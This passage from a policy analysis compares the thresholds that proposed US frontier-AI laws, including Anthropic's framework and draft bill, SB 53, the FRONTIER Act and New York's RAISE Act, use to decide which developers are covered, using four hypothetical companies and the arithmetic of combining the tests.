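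Developers above the thresholds would have to test for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. They would publish a risk report every six months, and outside evaluators would review it. The reports would also cover models used only inside the company if those were substantially riskier than the released ones. Anthropic wants a government agency to review the thresholds at least once a year, and suggests adding a capability threshold later if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

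Anthropic has an interest in these rules because they would apply to it and its main competitors. In a post about its donation to Public First Action, a political group, Anthropic calls the framework "the strongest policy proposal from any frontier lab or policymaker to date". The proposal exempts smaller rivals, so it isn't simply an attempt to burden them. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* describes an earlier version with a revenue threshold of about $100 million, so the newer one exempts more start-ups. But a company that writes its own rules can choose duties close to what it already does, so complying would cost it less than it would cost its competitors.

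The draft bill that Anthropic based on the framework is another reason for caution. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October 2026 that the bill would override some state laws and allow only a federal judge to suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that safety advocates complained the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. The bill was still an early private draft in November, and it is uncertain whether it keeps the framework's thresholds.

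### Four developers, four tests

Four hypothetical developers show how much the choice of trigger matters. Alder is a large laboratory, and Birch is an efficient newcomer. Cedar makes a small model that many people use. Elm has trained a powerful model with investors' money but uses it only internally and has no revenue.

| Developer | Compute: above 10^25 operations | Capability: can break into well-protected systems | Reach: above 10 million monthly users | Company: AI revenue above $500 million or AI research above $1 billion a year |
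|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Yes, 4 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes, 200 million | Yes, $8 billion and $6 billion |
| Birch | No, 6 × 10^24 | Yes | No, 200,000 | No, $20 million and $150 million |
| Cedar | No, 3 × 10^23 | No | Yes, 40 million | No, $90 million and $60 million |
| Elm | Yes, 2 × 10^26 | Yes | No, none | Yes, no revenue but $1.8 billion in research |

Only the capability test covers Birch, and only the reach test covers Cedar. Birch might have kept its compute low by training on a larger model's output. According to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York's RAISE Act originally covered models made this way, but the 2026 amendments removed that provision. Maldonado wants Congress to direct a federal AI centre to define frontier models by their capabilities, which could cover Birch again.

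A law that joined the four tests with "and" would exempt any developer that failed one, so it would cover only Alder. Joining them with "or" would cover all four developers, because each passes at least one.

Elm's position depends on whether a rule accepts high research spending in place of revenue. Anthropic's framework does, so it would cover Elm. Elm would avoid the heavier duties in SB 53, which apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, and those in the FRONTIER Act, which apply only to companies with both high AI spending and revenue above $50 million. Anthropic's framework also requires every covered company to have done large-scale training. Without that condition, high research spending alone would bring in a company that spent $1 billion on AI for driverless cars and never trained a large general-purpose model.

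Requiring developers to meet both tests, rather than either one, can greatly change how many mistakes a rule makes. Suppose a compute test misses 10% of dangerous developers, a company test misses 20%, and the misses are independent. A rule that requires both would miss 28% (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), while a rule that requires either would miss 2% (0.1 × 0.2). But requiring both also covers fewer harmless developers. If the tests wrongly cover 20% and 10% of them, again independently, a rule that requires both would cover 2% and a rule that requires either would cover 28%. In practice, the companies that spend the most also tend to train the largest models, so the two tests often agree and the choice matters less than in this example.

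A law with several triggers can attach different duties to each. Cedar's 40 million users are a good reason to require bias testing of its model, but not strict security. Elm's spending could trigger duties to secure its systems and report on its internal model. Only a capability test would show that Birch needs to restrict access to its model.
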